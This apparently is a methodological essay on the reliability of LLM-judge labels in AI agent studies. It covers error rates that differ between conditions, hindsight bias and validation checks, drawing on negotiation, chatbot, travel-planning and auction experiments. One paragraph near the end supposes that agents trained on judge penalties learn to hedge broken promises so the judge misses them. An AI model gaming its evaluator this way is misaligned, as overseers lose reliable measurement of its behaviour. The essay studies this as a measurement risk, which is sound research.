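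Even if a judge has the same J in both groups, it can flag different shares of transcripts when the prevalence is the same. For example, J is 0.50 with a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 20%, and also with 80% and 30%. At a prevalence of 20%, the judge flags 30% of transcripts in the first case and 40% in the second.

### Comparisons that went wrong

Crayton's data show that this can happen even with a judge that appears very accurate. Six models answered questions about 180 invented cities, films and scientists, under prompts that put varying pressure on them to answer. An automatic scorer, which combined fixed rules with an LLM judge for ambiguous cases, labelled whether each answer made an unsupported claim. On 288 answers, its F1 score was 0.92, and the published counts give a kappa of 0.85. The reference labels came from another language model, so these figures do not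 measure agreement with people.

The scorer's false-positive rate was 2.6% under one prompt and 33.3% under another, but with only 48 answers per prompt, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Crayton therefore compared the scorer with the reference model on 300 matched cases, using the same models and questions under each prompt. By the scorer's labels, models made unsupported claims 9.3 percentage points more often when the user expressed confidence in their knowledge than when the user neutrally asked them to reconsider. By the reference model's labels, the difference was 2.3 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The other two differences kept their direction, though one shrank from 11.3 points to 7.0.

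Fiedler's study has the advantage of known correct answers. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. These are the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge:

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference (points) |
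|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 74.6% | 98.8% | |
| Judge's specificity | 34.8% | 39.5% | |
| Judge's raw rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 |

The judge recognised nearly all of Qwen's correct answers but missed a quarter of Gemma's, so Qwen, the weaker model, seemed better. Correcting both models' rates with the error rates for Qwen enlarged the error, because the correction divided the wrong difference by Qwen's J of 0.38. The resulting 95% interval, from −49 to −19 points, excluded the true difference. With separate error rates for each model, the interval no longer excluded it, but ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++, which starts from human labels for each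 model, correctly put Gemma ahead but made the difference three times too large.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking whether the two values differ. In biology they clearly did, so a careful researcher would have noticed the problem. In mathematics the check would have missed it, because the confidence interval for the difference in J included zero. The two models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points there, but Mistral Large's labels put Gemma 4.6 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's error rates imply kappas of about 0.42 for Gemma's answers and 0.57 for Qwen's, which are typical for a behaviour that takes interpretation. The judge's sensitivity was 6 points lower for Gemma's answers, and the interval for that difference excluded zero. Researchers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well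 as J.

Fiedler also simulated comparisons with a true difference of 5 points. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, applying the same correction to both gave a more biased estimate than leaving the judge's rates uncorrected. PPI++ stayed fairly accurate throughout because it used separate human labels for each model.

### A rule that sorts behaviours by kappa

Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, turn the common claim into an explicit rule. They trained versions of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, and used four small language models to label 22 behaviours in users' replies, such as agreeing with the chatbot or expressing distress. They sorted the behaviours by Fleiss' kappa:

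- Eight behaviours with a kappa of at least 0.43 are usable.
- Ten with a kappa between 0.24 and 0.40 "support a direction but not a magnitude".
- Four with a kappa of 0.17 or less should be disregarded.

These kappas measure agreement among the four judges on 5,000 exchanges, not agreement with humans. Models can agree because they make the same mistakes, as Mao's astronomy study suggested. Even a kappa against human labels would not justify the middle tier, because the direction of the difference between conditions depends on whether error rates are equal in both.

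Zhu and colleagues give a separate argument for equal errors. In their simulated conversations, the same judge labels the same position in each conversation under both versions of the chatbot, so they expect its bias to cancel. They checked this for a version that chose, from four candidate replies, the one that a separate model predicted users would be most likely to agree with. Each judge found that agreement rose, by 7.3 to 9.2 points, although the rates they found in the original exchanges ranged from 8.5% to 22.2%. This is good evidence that the rise wasn't peculiar to one judge, and a bias that adds the same number of points to both conditions would cancel.

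However, a judge's mistakes may depend on the text, which changes with the chatbot. Choosing replies for agreement also made the simulated users' messages 2.4 words shorter on average. Shorter messages give all four judges less text to assess, so they might all miss more distress. Zhu and colleagues sensibly interpret the fall in labelled distress as users disclosing less, not feeling better.

The smaller the difference between two conditions, the closer the judge's error rates in them must be for the comparison to hold. In a live test with about 4,200 users in each group, the share of exchanges in which users seemed to gain an insight rose from 9.2% to 10.15%. A false-positive rate about one point higher in the new version's conversations would produce the same rise. An 8-point rise found by each of four judges is much harder to explain this way.

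### Wrong conclusions across many comparisons

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often model-generated labels lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts, producing 13 million labels. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, mostly about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the original human labels gave.

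Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from small models did for about half. Missing a real effect was the more common mistake, as expected from attenuation. Even when the labels correctly showed a significant effect, its estimated size was often wrong.

For 68.3% of the real differences, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant result in the opposite direction. This figure counts the worst of many combinations, so it is not the chance that an honest researcher gets the sign wrong. But somebody who tried several judges and reported the most convenient one could usually reverse the finding.

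Of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion that the researchers could explain, the model's labelling accuracy accounted for only 8% and task characteristics for 21%. The strongest predictor was how close a result was to the significance threshold. Among hypotheses with p-values near 0.05, up to about 70% of conclusions were wrong. The risk did not correlate with agreement between human annotators.

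The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But like Crayton's and Fiedler's, these results support the conclusion that a judge's agreement with humans is a poor guide to whether a particular comparison will hold. A large difference is much more likely to hold than one that barely reaches significance.

### Labels and outcomes in the negotiation study

For each round outcome, Yao and colleagues report the percentage of rounds to which the judge applied each label. Rounds were "suboptimal" if they fell short of the best joint reward without being overdrawn.

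| Label | Optimal | Suboptimal | Overdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned mental models | 17.1 | 19.8 | 38.8 |
| Agreement abandonment | 7.4 | 20.8 | 41.7 |
| Coordination withdrawal | 11.9 | 66.4 | 32.8 |
| Domain specialization | 43.9 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Misalignment recovery | 29.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Voluntary project disclosure | 53.0 | 59.8 | 56.8 |
| Fairness appeal | 11.9 | 23.6 | 23.3 |
| Threatening language | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

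Some of these associations are partly built into the labels. The coordination withdrawal label requires that a more valuable plan was available, and the codebook lets the judge use the round's outcome to decide whether one was. In an optimal round, the agents already have the best joint reward, so the label should rarely apply. The gap between 11.9% and 66.4% therefore largely repeats what the software had already measured.

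Domain specialization requires the agents' purchases to stay within their agreed division, and an overdraw usually means that both agents tried to buy the same resource, so the rate of domain specialization in overdrawn rounds is almost guaranteed to be near zero.

If two agents agree on a feasible split, the round can be overdrawn only if at least one of them breaks the agreement. The agreement abandonment label can still distinguish such rounds from those in which the agents never agreed on anything. But a judge shown that the round failed may be more likely to treat a vague remark as a broken promise. In the published example where an agent said it was "leaning toward fiber" and then bought none, the round was overdrawn, and the annotation mentions the overdraw.

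Hindsight would have to be very strong to explain the whole association. The judge labelled abandonment in 41.7% of overdrawn rounds and about 12.5% of the others. If the true abandonment rate were 12% in both groups and the judge's sensitivity were 75%, as in the validation subset, its false-positive rate would have to be about 37% in overdrawn rounds and 4% in the others. Part of the association is therefore probably real, but the human check could not confirm this because a representative subset of 40 rounds would contain only about six overdrawn ones.

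The results for misalignment recovery are more direct evidence that error rates vary with the outcome. Opus wrongly flagged recovery in an estimated 32% of the validation rounds that had none. At that rate, it would have flagged around 146 of the roughly 452 overdrawn rounds in the full collection even if none contained a recovery, but it flagged only about four. Sampling error in the small validation subset cannot easily explain this gap, since even a false-positive rate of 19%, the low end of the confidence interval, would produce about 86 flags.

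Yao and colleagues say recovery is rare in overdrawn rounds because the label requires an agent to visibly accept the correction, not just attempt one. That may explain why there were few real recoveries, but Opus must also have made almost no false positives in these rounds. The rounds may have been easier to judge, or Opus may have inferred from the overdraw that no repair had taken place. Its false-positive rate there was probably far below the rate in the validation subset, so the comparison between 0.9% and 29.5% mixes a difference in behaviour with a difference in the judge's errors.

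The last three labels in the table depend only on what agents said publicly, so their definitions do not tie them to the outcome. The judge still saw how each round ended, but these labels' associations with the outcome are the easiest to check by hiding the ending from the judge.

### The effect of full transparency

In a further experiment, Yao and colleagues ran 120 games in which Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini saw each other's projects before they began to talk. Gemini labelled 1.0% of rounds (5 rounds) as having misaligned mental models, compared with 37.5% (about 180 rounds) in the original games between the same two models.

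The same test shows that Gemini's error rates must have changed here too. According to the reconstructed counts, Gemini correctly flagged 11 of the 16 misaligned rounds in the validation subset and wrongly flagged 4 of the other 24, a false-positive rate of 17%. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 80 of the 480 transparent rounds. Even at 7%, the low end of the interval, it would have flagged more than 30.

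Even so, misalignment probably did fall in the transparent condition. If 20% of rounds were really misaligned in both conditions, Gemini's sensitivity would have had to fall from about 69% to 5% or less, and its false positives almost disappear, for it to flag only 1% of the transparent rounds. A real fall also has an obvious explanation, since showing the agents both lists would prevent confusion about project names. Both agents' projects have the same names, such as "project_c", and in one published example the agents argue about what project_c requires because each is looking at its own list.

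The size of the fall is much less certain, and it can't be determined from the outcome measures. Overdraws fell from 12.3% to 8.1% of rounds, but the pairs reached the best joint reward no more often than before. Gemini may have been more likely to miss a misunderstanding once the agents had full information. Someone could check this quickly by reading 30 randomly chosen transparent rounds. If 20% of these rounds were misaligned, the chance of finding none in 30 would be about one in 800.

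Yao and colleagues also report that agreement abandonment hardly changed, from 14.8% to 13.8%. They conclude that agents need a different kind of help to keep their commitments. But attenuation makes it easy to miss a real change. If we treat the rounds as independent and Gemini's J for this label as exactly 0.66, its value in the subset, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 5. Such a fall would be substantial for a behaviour that the judge finds in only 15% of rounds.

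### Hiding the condition and the outcome

The simplest precaution is to remove unnecessary information that could influence the judge. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example in which two judges checked whether an agent had moved a database correctly. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but the judge that had also received a false note from a supposed expert failed the run, while the other passed it.

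Telling a judge to ignore such information may not be enough. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the influence of earlier scores on a judge in the case it examined. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that prestige cues alone moved labels by 12 to 13 points, and notes that such errors can exaggerate or reverse a relationship as well as weaken it.

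Some labels depend on the outcome, such as whether an agent broke an agreement about what to buy. Researchers can split such a label into two steps. The judge reads only the messages and records what each agent committed to buy, and software then compares these commitments with the actual purchases. Because the judge doesn't see the purchases, it can't use hindsight to decide what counts as a commitment.

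Hiding the condition is harder because the transcript may reveal it. Agents that can see each other's projects will probably mention them, so researchers still need to measure the judge's errors in each condition.

### Checking the judge in each group

A test for different error rates between conditions is only useful if it has enough data. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* studied whether image generators benefit from writing a plan before they draw. A judge rated how well each image matched its description, from 0 to 2. To check whether the judge favoured some kinds of plan, the researchers compared its ratings with human ratings on 21 images from each of eight conditions. They found no sign of a difference (p = 0.95), but recognised that the test would have missed a bias smaller than about 0.45 points. Several effects they wanted to report were smaller than that.

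The researchers then had two people rate images for 40 new prompts under each of four conditions. The judge had rated images from a short, correct description 0.38 points higher than images from the generator's own longer plan. The human ratings differed by only 0.03 points, so the researchers withdrew the claim that the short description was better. The judge and humans differed by 2.2 standard errors in one of four comparisons, which could still be chance. Withdrawing the claim was still reasonable, because the earlier test had given no real assurance that the judge was unbiased.

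Rating matched cases under both conditions is usually the better design, because it removes variation between prompts and directly measures the difference the researchers want to report. By contrast, Crayton estimates that distinguishing a false-positive rate of 20% from one of 30% takes about 292 items without the behaviour in each group. At a prevalence of 20%, that means labelling about 365 transcripts per group by hand.

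Matched cases are also useful when researchers divide the validation subset by outcome. *trajectory-judge* (2026) warns that sensitivity calculated separately for each outcome can make a judge appear to have an ability it lacks. For example, a judge that flags every failed run will catch all the faults in those runs, even if it cannot recognise a fault. Reporting its false-positive rate for failed runs would reveal this, as would testing it on pairs of runs that differ only in whether they contain the fault.

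Running a second judge from a different model family costs little and can reveal some of these problems. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that if a model's errors are related to the groups being compared, the result depends on which model the researchers chose. In the image study, the first judge scored a sentence from an unrelated language model higher than the generator's own plan, by 0.13 points on one system and 0.11 on another. With a second judge, the differences were 0.00 and 0.05.

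Error rates do not always differ between groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of annotators from different demographic groups on three datasets. The difference in the model's error rate was significant in none of 21 tests after correcting for the number of tests. However, those groups were made up of annotators, not texts produced under different conditions. Two groups can also have the same overall error rate when the mistakes are mostly false positives in one and false negatives in the other, which would badly distort a comparison. Researchers should therefore report sensitivity and specificity for each group, with confidence intervals.

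When the comparison matters and the judge's kappa is near 0.40, researchers can also base their estimate of the difference on human labels from both groups. With 100 randomly chosen transcripts per group and a behaviour that occurs in about 30% of them, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 13 percentage points either way. Adding the judge's labels with PPI++ would reduce that only to about 12 points.

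## When judge-label prevalence can serve as exploratory process evidence

When a judge's kappa is near 0.40, human labels are usually the better basis for a prevalence estimate or an important comparison. The judge's labels may still help explain a result established another way, which is mainly how Yao and colleagues use them in the negotiation study.

The judge labelled agreement abandonment in 41.7% of overdrawn rounds. When the labels serve as process evidence, researchers can use them to investigate how those rounds failed, but rely on the software to establish that they did fail. If the evidence is also exploratory, the figure is only a reason to test whether broken agreements cause overdraws. Concluding that agents broke agreements in about two fifths of overdrawn rounds would require treating the labels as ground truth.

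Process evidence can also be confirmatory. For example, if software compared what agents promised to buy with what they bought in a new set of games, the result could confirm a hypothesis about the process. Dubois and colleagues describe LLM scanners as useful for finding transcripts to review, but warn that exploration alone "is not sufficient to establish rigorous evidence".

### The argument for exploratory use

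Weak labels seem good enough for exploratory use if five things are true:

1. The main result rests on measures that do not need the judge.
2. The label captures the behaviour it is meant to capture.
3. The judge's errors do not follow the comparison.
4. The researchers did not pick the pattern from many others without saying so.
5. They word the conclusion as a hypothesis.

If all five hold, a wrong label should do little harm beyond prompting a follow-up experiment that finds nothing. But each is open to a serious objection.

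A simple way to check whether the main result needs the judge is to delete all the judge's labels and see which conclusions remain. The negotiation study mostly passes. Yao and colleagues describe four ways in which pairs of agents fail, and software alone supports three of them:

- Two of the three models reached the best joint reward less often (by 6 to 8 percentage points) when one agent lost its memory after each round.
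- Agents often stuck with a poor plan. Of 339 rounds that fell short and that the pair could have improved, 29% repeated the previous purchases exactly.
- Agents split a resource equally, and did worse than they could have, in 6% of rounds.

The fourth failure is that agents lose track of their commitments. The evidence is the abandonment label and transcripts that the researchers read themselves.

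Most readers will probably remember the explanation. The paper's abstract places the bottleneck in "joint plan formation, commitment, and execution", but overdraw rates cannot show that commitment is the problem. In the experiment where agents saw each other's projects, software measurements showed that joint reward rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum, while agents became twice as likely to repeat a poor set of purchases (from 23.1% to 46.7%). This is good evidence that sharing information does not solve everything, but it also cannot show that agents still had trouble keeping commitments. That claim depends on the judge's abandonment labels.

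The objection seems right, and applying the test to each claim separately addresses it. In the negotiation study, the claim that "pairs fail even when they share information" passes the test. The claim that "pairs fail because they do not keep commitments" does not, so only that claim needs to be worded as a hypothesis.

### Why agreement is not validity

Kappa measures how well a judge agrees with people who use the same codebook. If the codebook's questions don't capture the behaviour being studied, the judge and the annotators can agree almost perfectly while measuring something else.

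This apparently happened in the study of travel-planning agents that Rodrigues re-scored. The agent with the wrong destination was a booking agent, and its teammates were a planner and an adviser. The original judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared each output with six facts about the trip and flagged each fact it contradicted. The flags gave an error rate of 28.9% when the agents worked separately and 55.4% when each received everything the others wrote. Rodrigues concluded that one agent's mistake was contaminating its teammates.

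However, an agent that has seen its teammates' work may write that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task says Barcelona. The judge flagged this sentence because it contains the wrong destination, even though the agent had noticed the mistake and not adopted it.

For the re-score, three new judges separated such reports from assertions. Of the 50 outputs by planners and advisers who had seen the booking agent's mistake, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source, one gave the right destination, and none asserted the wrong one, according to the majority of the judges. Rodrigues withdrew the contamination claim.

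The original judge had mostly done what its prompt asked. When Rodrigues counted every mention of a wrong value, the new judges' labels had a kappa of 0.71 with the original flags and also showed a 20-point rise. Human annotators with the same instructions would probably have agreed with the original judge too, and a kappa of 0.71 would have looked reassuring.

Sharing outputs gives agents more errors to mention, so the mistake affected the comparison. Planners and advisers wrote five of the eight scored outputs in each run, and the booking agent's mistake affected two of the six facts. Even if planners and advisers never adopted the mistake, mentioning it could raise the error rate by up to 5/8 × 2/6, or 20.8 percentage points. Mentions that attributed the mistake to somebody else raised the rate by 20.4 percentage points, nearly the maximum.

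No human has checked the new labels yet, and three judges can all make the same mistake. Rodrigues tested whether the new score could detect errors at all and found it was 12 points higher in runs with planted errors than in runs without them. But 97% of that difference came from the booking agent, which had instructions to state the wrong values, so the test does not show that the judges would notice a teammate adopting a mistake.

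In later runs with Claude judges and 40 new trials per condition, sharing outputs lowered the rate of asserted errors by 5.1 points if both judges had to agree on an error, and raised it by 1.6 points if one judge was enough. In the earlier runs with Llama agents, 2 of 40 teammate outputs asserted the wrong destination. Agents may therefore sometimes adopt each other's mistakes, but none of these estimates is close to the original 26.5 points.

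The abandonment label in the negotiation study raises a similar question, because its codebook counts remarks such as "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" as commitments. Gemini and the human annotator both followed this rule, so their kappa of 0.63 does not show whether partners plan around such remarks. Researchers could check this by reading each agent's private reasoning, which the transcripts include.

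### Could the human labels have exposed a bad judge?

Even with the right question, a judge may reach a respectable kappa without paying attention to the behaviour. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose a measure of this risk, which they call validation power:

validation power = human agreement with the labels − agreement of the best predictor that ignores the behaviour

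Both agreement figures are corrected for chance. The predictor can use only superficial features, such as text length, punctuation or the number of hedging words. If the predictor agrees with the labels as well as a person does, validation power is zero, and even high agreement between a judge and those labels is uninformative.

Chen and colleagues tried such predictors on four public collections of paired answers. Guessing would match the labels for half the pairs, and the predictors matched them for 55% to 67%. The highest figure was for MT-Bench, where people had chosen the better answer. A judge that matches 80% of those choices is therefore less impressive than it seems, because a program that cannot assess answer quality would match 67%.

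The negotiation study's published results allow a rough version of this check. Suppose a rule reads no messages and marks coordination withdrawal in every round that fell short of the best joint reward but was not overdrawn. The published rates imply that this rule would mark 32% of rounds and have a kappa of about 0.49 with Opus's labels. A rule that marks agreement abandonment in every overdrawn round would have a kappa of only 0.28 with Gemini's labels.

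Opus may still have used the conversations, because under the codebook's definition of withdrawal, correct labels should follow the outcome to some extent. But if the human's labels follow the outcome as closely as Opus's do, a judge that ignored the conversations could also have reached a kappa near 0.49 in the human check. Opus's kappa of 0.70 would then be much weaker evidence that it can recognise a retreat. Calculating kappa only on rounds that fell short without being overdrawn would solve this, because the outcome would no longer help a judge guess the label.

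Researchers can also edit a text slightly and see whether the judge's label changes when it should. Chen and colleagues did this with seven judges that rated whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Three people confirmed which edits made a claim stronger or broader. The judges correctly kept their verdict after 94.5% of purely stylistic edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. This rate was lowest, at 21%, for edits that removed a hedge.

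This result is worrying for the abandonment label, which depends on distinguishing "I might take wood" from a firmer statement. Most of the seven judges were small, inexpensive models doing a different task, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may well be better at this. Changing "might" to "will" in some real negotiation messages and rerunning the judge could test that.

### Errors, selection and wording

Differential error may be the hardest of the five conditions to check, because a validation subset of 40 rounds contains too few rounds of each outcome. A follow-up experiment could expose a false hypothesis, but this supports exploratory use only if somebody runs the experiment. Hiding the ending from the judge is worthwhile even in exploratory work, because following up labels that only restate the outcome wastes effort.

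Agreement abandonment seems the most useful source of a hypothesis among the negotiation labels most strongly associated with outcomes, because hindsight or the label's definition is unlikely to explain the whole association.

The risk of picking a striking pattern from many is easier to quantify. Yao and colleagues' main figure on the labels covers eight labels and two comparisons, giving up to 16 differences. If none of the labels were related to the outcomes and all 16 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level would be 56%. Yao and colleagues handle this risk well by publishing the rates for all eight labels.

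Selection also occurred earlier and less visibly, when an exploratory model proposed the patterns behind the labels. If the model proposed a pattern because it was common in failed rounds, the resulting label will probably be common in failed rounds when researchers count it in the same games. Publishing every label does not fix this. Only new games can show whether the pattern holds beyond the games it came from.

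Readers can treat the percentages as findings even if the methods section calls the labels exploratory. Yao and colleagues are careful in several places, for example when they write "judge-labeled" and call the analysis correlational. But their abstract mentions neither the judge nor the exploratory status of its labels. It lists lost commitments alongside the failures that software measured, so someone who reads only the abstract cannot tell that the evidence for lost commitments is weaker.

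When an abstract drops the qualification, its authors seem partly responsible for readers who miss it. It is better to include the qualification in any sentence that uses the number, as in "a judge that agreed moderately with one annotator labelled abandonment more often in overdrawn rounds". Researchers could also rank the labels by frequency instead of reporting percentages to one decimal place, and leave the labels out of the abstract until a test has confirmed the pattern. Careful wording is not enough when halving a judge-based percentage would change a paper's conclusion. In that case, the researchers need human labels.

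### Two ways to limit what the labels do

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) studied whether clearer instructions help AI agents bid in auctions. In the main type of auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is always to bid what the item is worth to you. Software can calculate the main outcome, which is the difference between an agent's bid and the item's value to that agent.

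The agents also wrote a short plan before each bid. Keyword rules sorted the plans by strategy, and Claude Haiku 4.5 independently labelled 2,573 of them without seeing the bid or which model made it. Kappa between the rules and the judge was 0.36 with ten labels and 0.55 after merging similar ones. Zhu and colleagues therefore report only the merged categories and never use the judge's labels as an outcome. No person has labelled the plans yet, so neither kappa measures agreement with humans.

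The precaution mattered because plans and bids often changed independently. Telling agents that their bid decides whether they win, not what they pay, reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.95, but none of the 600 plans written under this instruction repeated the point. Another prompt told agents to consider the worst case. It raised the share of plans with worst-case language from 2% to 43% but had no detectable effect on bids, so anyone who judged the two prompts by the plans would have chosen the wrong one.

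Errors in the text labels could change the finding that the plans did not improve, but not the finding about bids. Keyword rules flagged only 3 of 21,990 plans as repeating the point about winning and paying. Using a broader definition, the judge labelled 2.7% of its sample from the four main models as explaining why honest bidding is safe. Both figures are low, but they differ by a factor of about 200.

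*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge's score as its outcome. The benchmark tests whether chatbots notice needs that users have not stated, and GPT-5.4 grades each response as a pass, a partial pass or a fail. On 45 responses rated by at least three people, the judge had a kappa of 0.45 with the majority rating (0.59 if near misses count as partial agreement). Following a rule they had set in advance, the researchers excluded one rater whose ratings barely agreed with the judge's. The exclusion changed the results little, but it makes the check slightly circular.

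Harfi and colleagues claim only that the judge is accurate enough to compare overall pass rates, not that it can replace a human. Averaging over many responses reduces random errors, but not errors that favour one model. To test for this bias, they had two other judges grade seven of the models on 50 of the conversations. The kappas between pairs of judges ranged from 0.35 to 0.46.

GPT-5.5 scored highest with all three judges at offering useful help after the user had declared a task finished, but its lead over the next model was 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6. On the benchmark as a whole, GPT-5.5 came first with GPT-5.4 as the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B came first with either of the others. The choice of judge therefore changed which model came first even when only totals were used. Zhu and colleagues' restriction is stronger because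 no mistake by their judge can change a bid.

### What each use needs

| Use of the labels | What it needs beyond a kappa near 0.40 |
|---|---|
| Finding transcripts to read | Enough correct flags to be worth the reading time, and a random sample of unflagged transcripts if missed cases matter |
| Ranking hypotheses | The five conditions above, and results for every label and comparison |
| Comparing conditions | Error rates for each condition, or random human-labelled samples from both |
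| Stating prevalence | A random human-labelled sample large enough to give a useful estimate without the judge |
| Judging one transcript | A person who reads it with the codebook, and a second reader if the consequences are serious |
| Training or release decisions | Outcome measures that do not need the judge, human review of the decisive cases, and new checks of the judge after training |

Training on a judge's verdicts can change which of the judge's mistakes matter. Chen and colleagues point out that a model trained this way may exploit whatever the judge cannot distinguish. Suppose developers penalised negotiating agents each time the judge flagged them for abandoning an agreement. If the judge tends to miss broken promises that contain a hedge, the agents might learn to hedge instead of keeping their word. Flags would then become rarer, and the kappa measured before training would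 no longer describe the judge's accuracy.

### Testing a hypothesis from the labels

The abandonment label suggests that agents overdraw because they don't buy what they said they would. Researchers could test this by checking whether rounds with a broken commitment are overdrawn more often than other rounds, and whether reminding agents of their commitments reduces overdraws.

The test should use new games, since both the label and the pattern came from the original 720. Yao and colleagues have made the game available, so other researchers could run it with the same or different models.

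Before running the games, the researchers should write down the definition of a broken commitment, the main comparison and what they will conclude from each possible result. Rodrigues's re-score shows why this helps. In a plan saved nine seconds before the first judge call, Rodrigues expected asserted errors to rise by 7 to 8 points. The estimate was instead a fall of 2 points, and the rules fixed in advance required Rodrigues to reframe the paper. The plan was in a private repository, so a public registration would have been better still.

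Software can do much of the labelling. In one published round, an agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood, and its partner agreed to take 8 stone and 2 wood. The first agent then requested 10 wood. Together they had requested 12 wood when only 10 were available, so both got nothing. Once somebody has recorded the promised quantities, a program can identify the broken commitment by subtracting them from the quantities requested.

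The same round shows why the check should cover only what the agent did. In its private reasoning, the agent assumes that its partner took "around 5-8 stone as discussed", yet Yao and colleagues call the behaviour "proposer amnesia" and write that this reasoning contains no reference to the agreement. The agent may have forgotten the agreement, remembered it badly or ignored it, and its purchases don't show which.

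Recording the promises still requires some interpretation of the messages. Simple text rules could find statements with explicit quantities, and a judge that sees only the messages could handle the rest. Restricting the main test to explicit quantities would make it more reliable, but the result would not apply to vaguer remarks such as "leaning toward fiber". The researchers could also add games in which a scripted agent announces one purchase and makes another, to check that the method detects known mismatches.

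Human labels matter most at the extraction step. Two people could read the messages from 100 overdrawn rounds and 100 other rounds, chosen at random from as many different games as possible, and record each agent's commitments without seeing the purchases or the outcome. Software would then compare the commitments with the purchases. If the true rates of broken commitments were close to the judge's figures of about 42% and 12%, the 95% interval for the 30-point difference would extend about 12 points either way, which would be enough to confirm the difference without using the judge's labels.

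Even a confirmed association would not show that broken commitments cause overdraws, since hard rounds might produce both. Testing causation requires an intervention. Just before the purchase, half of the pairs could see a reminder of the quantities each agent last promised, while the other half see an equally long reminder of an irrelevant rule. The outcome would be the overdraw rate, which can be measured without a judge. In games where the agents' goals conflict most, 24.7% of rounds were overdrawn. Detecting a fall to 15% would take about 260 independent rounds per group, or roughly 105 games if rounds from the same game have an intraclass correlation of 0.2.

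An intervention suggested by a judge's labels may not work. Yao and colleagues recommend helping agents keep track of what their partners know and want, partly because the judge found so many misaligned mental models in overdrawn rounds. Yet when they prompted agents in a small trial to think about the partner's likely strategy, 16.3% of rounds reached the best joint reward, compared with 20.7% without the prompt. The trial was too small to show that the prompt did harm, but it provided no evidence that such prompts help.

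The researchers should measure broken commitments and joint reward as well as overdraws. If the reminder reduces both broken commitments and overdraws, the hypothesis has good support. If agents keep their promises more often but overdraw just as much, broken promises were probably not the main cause. If overdraws fall only because agents have become more cautious and buy less, joint reward will show that the reminder has not helped them coordinate.
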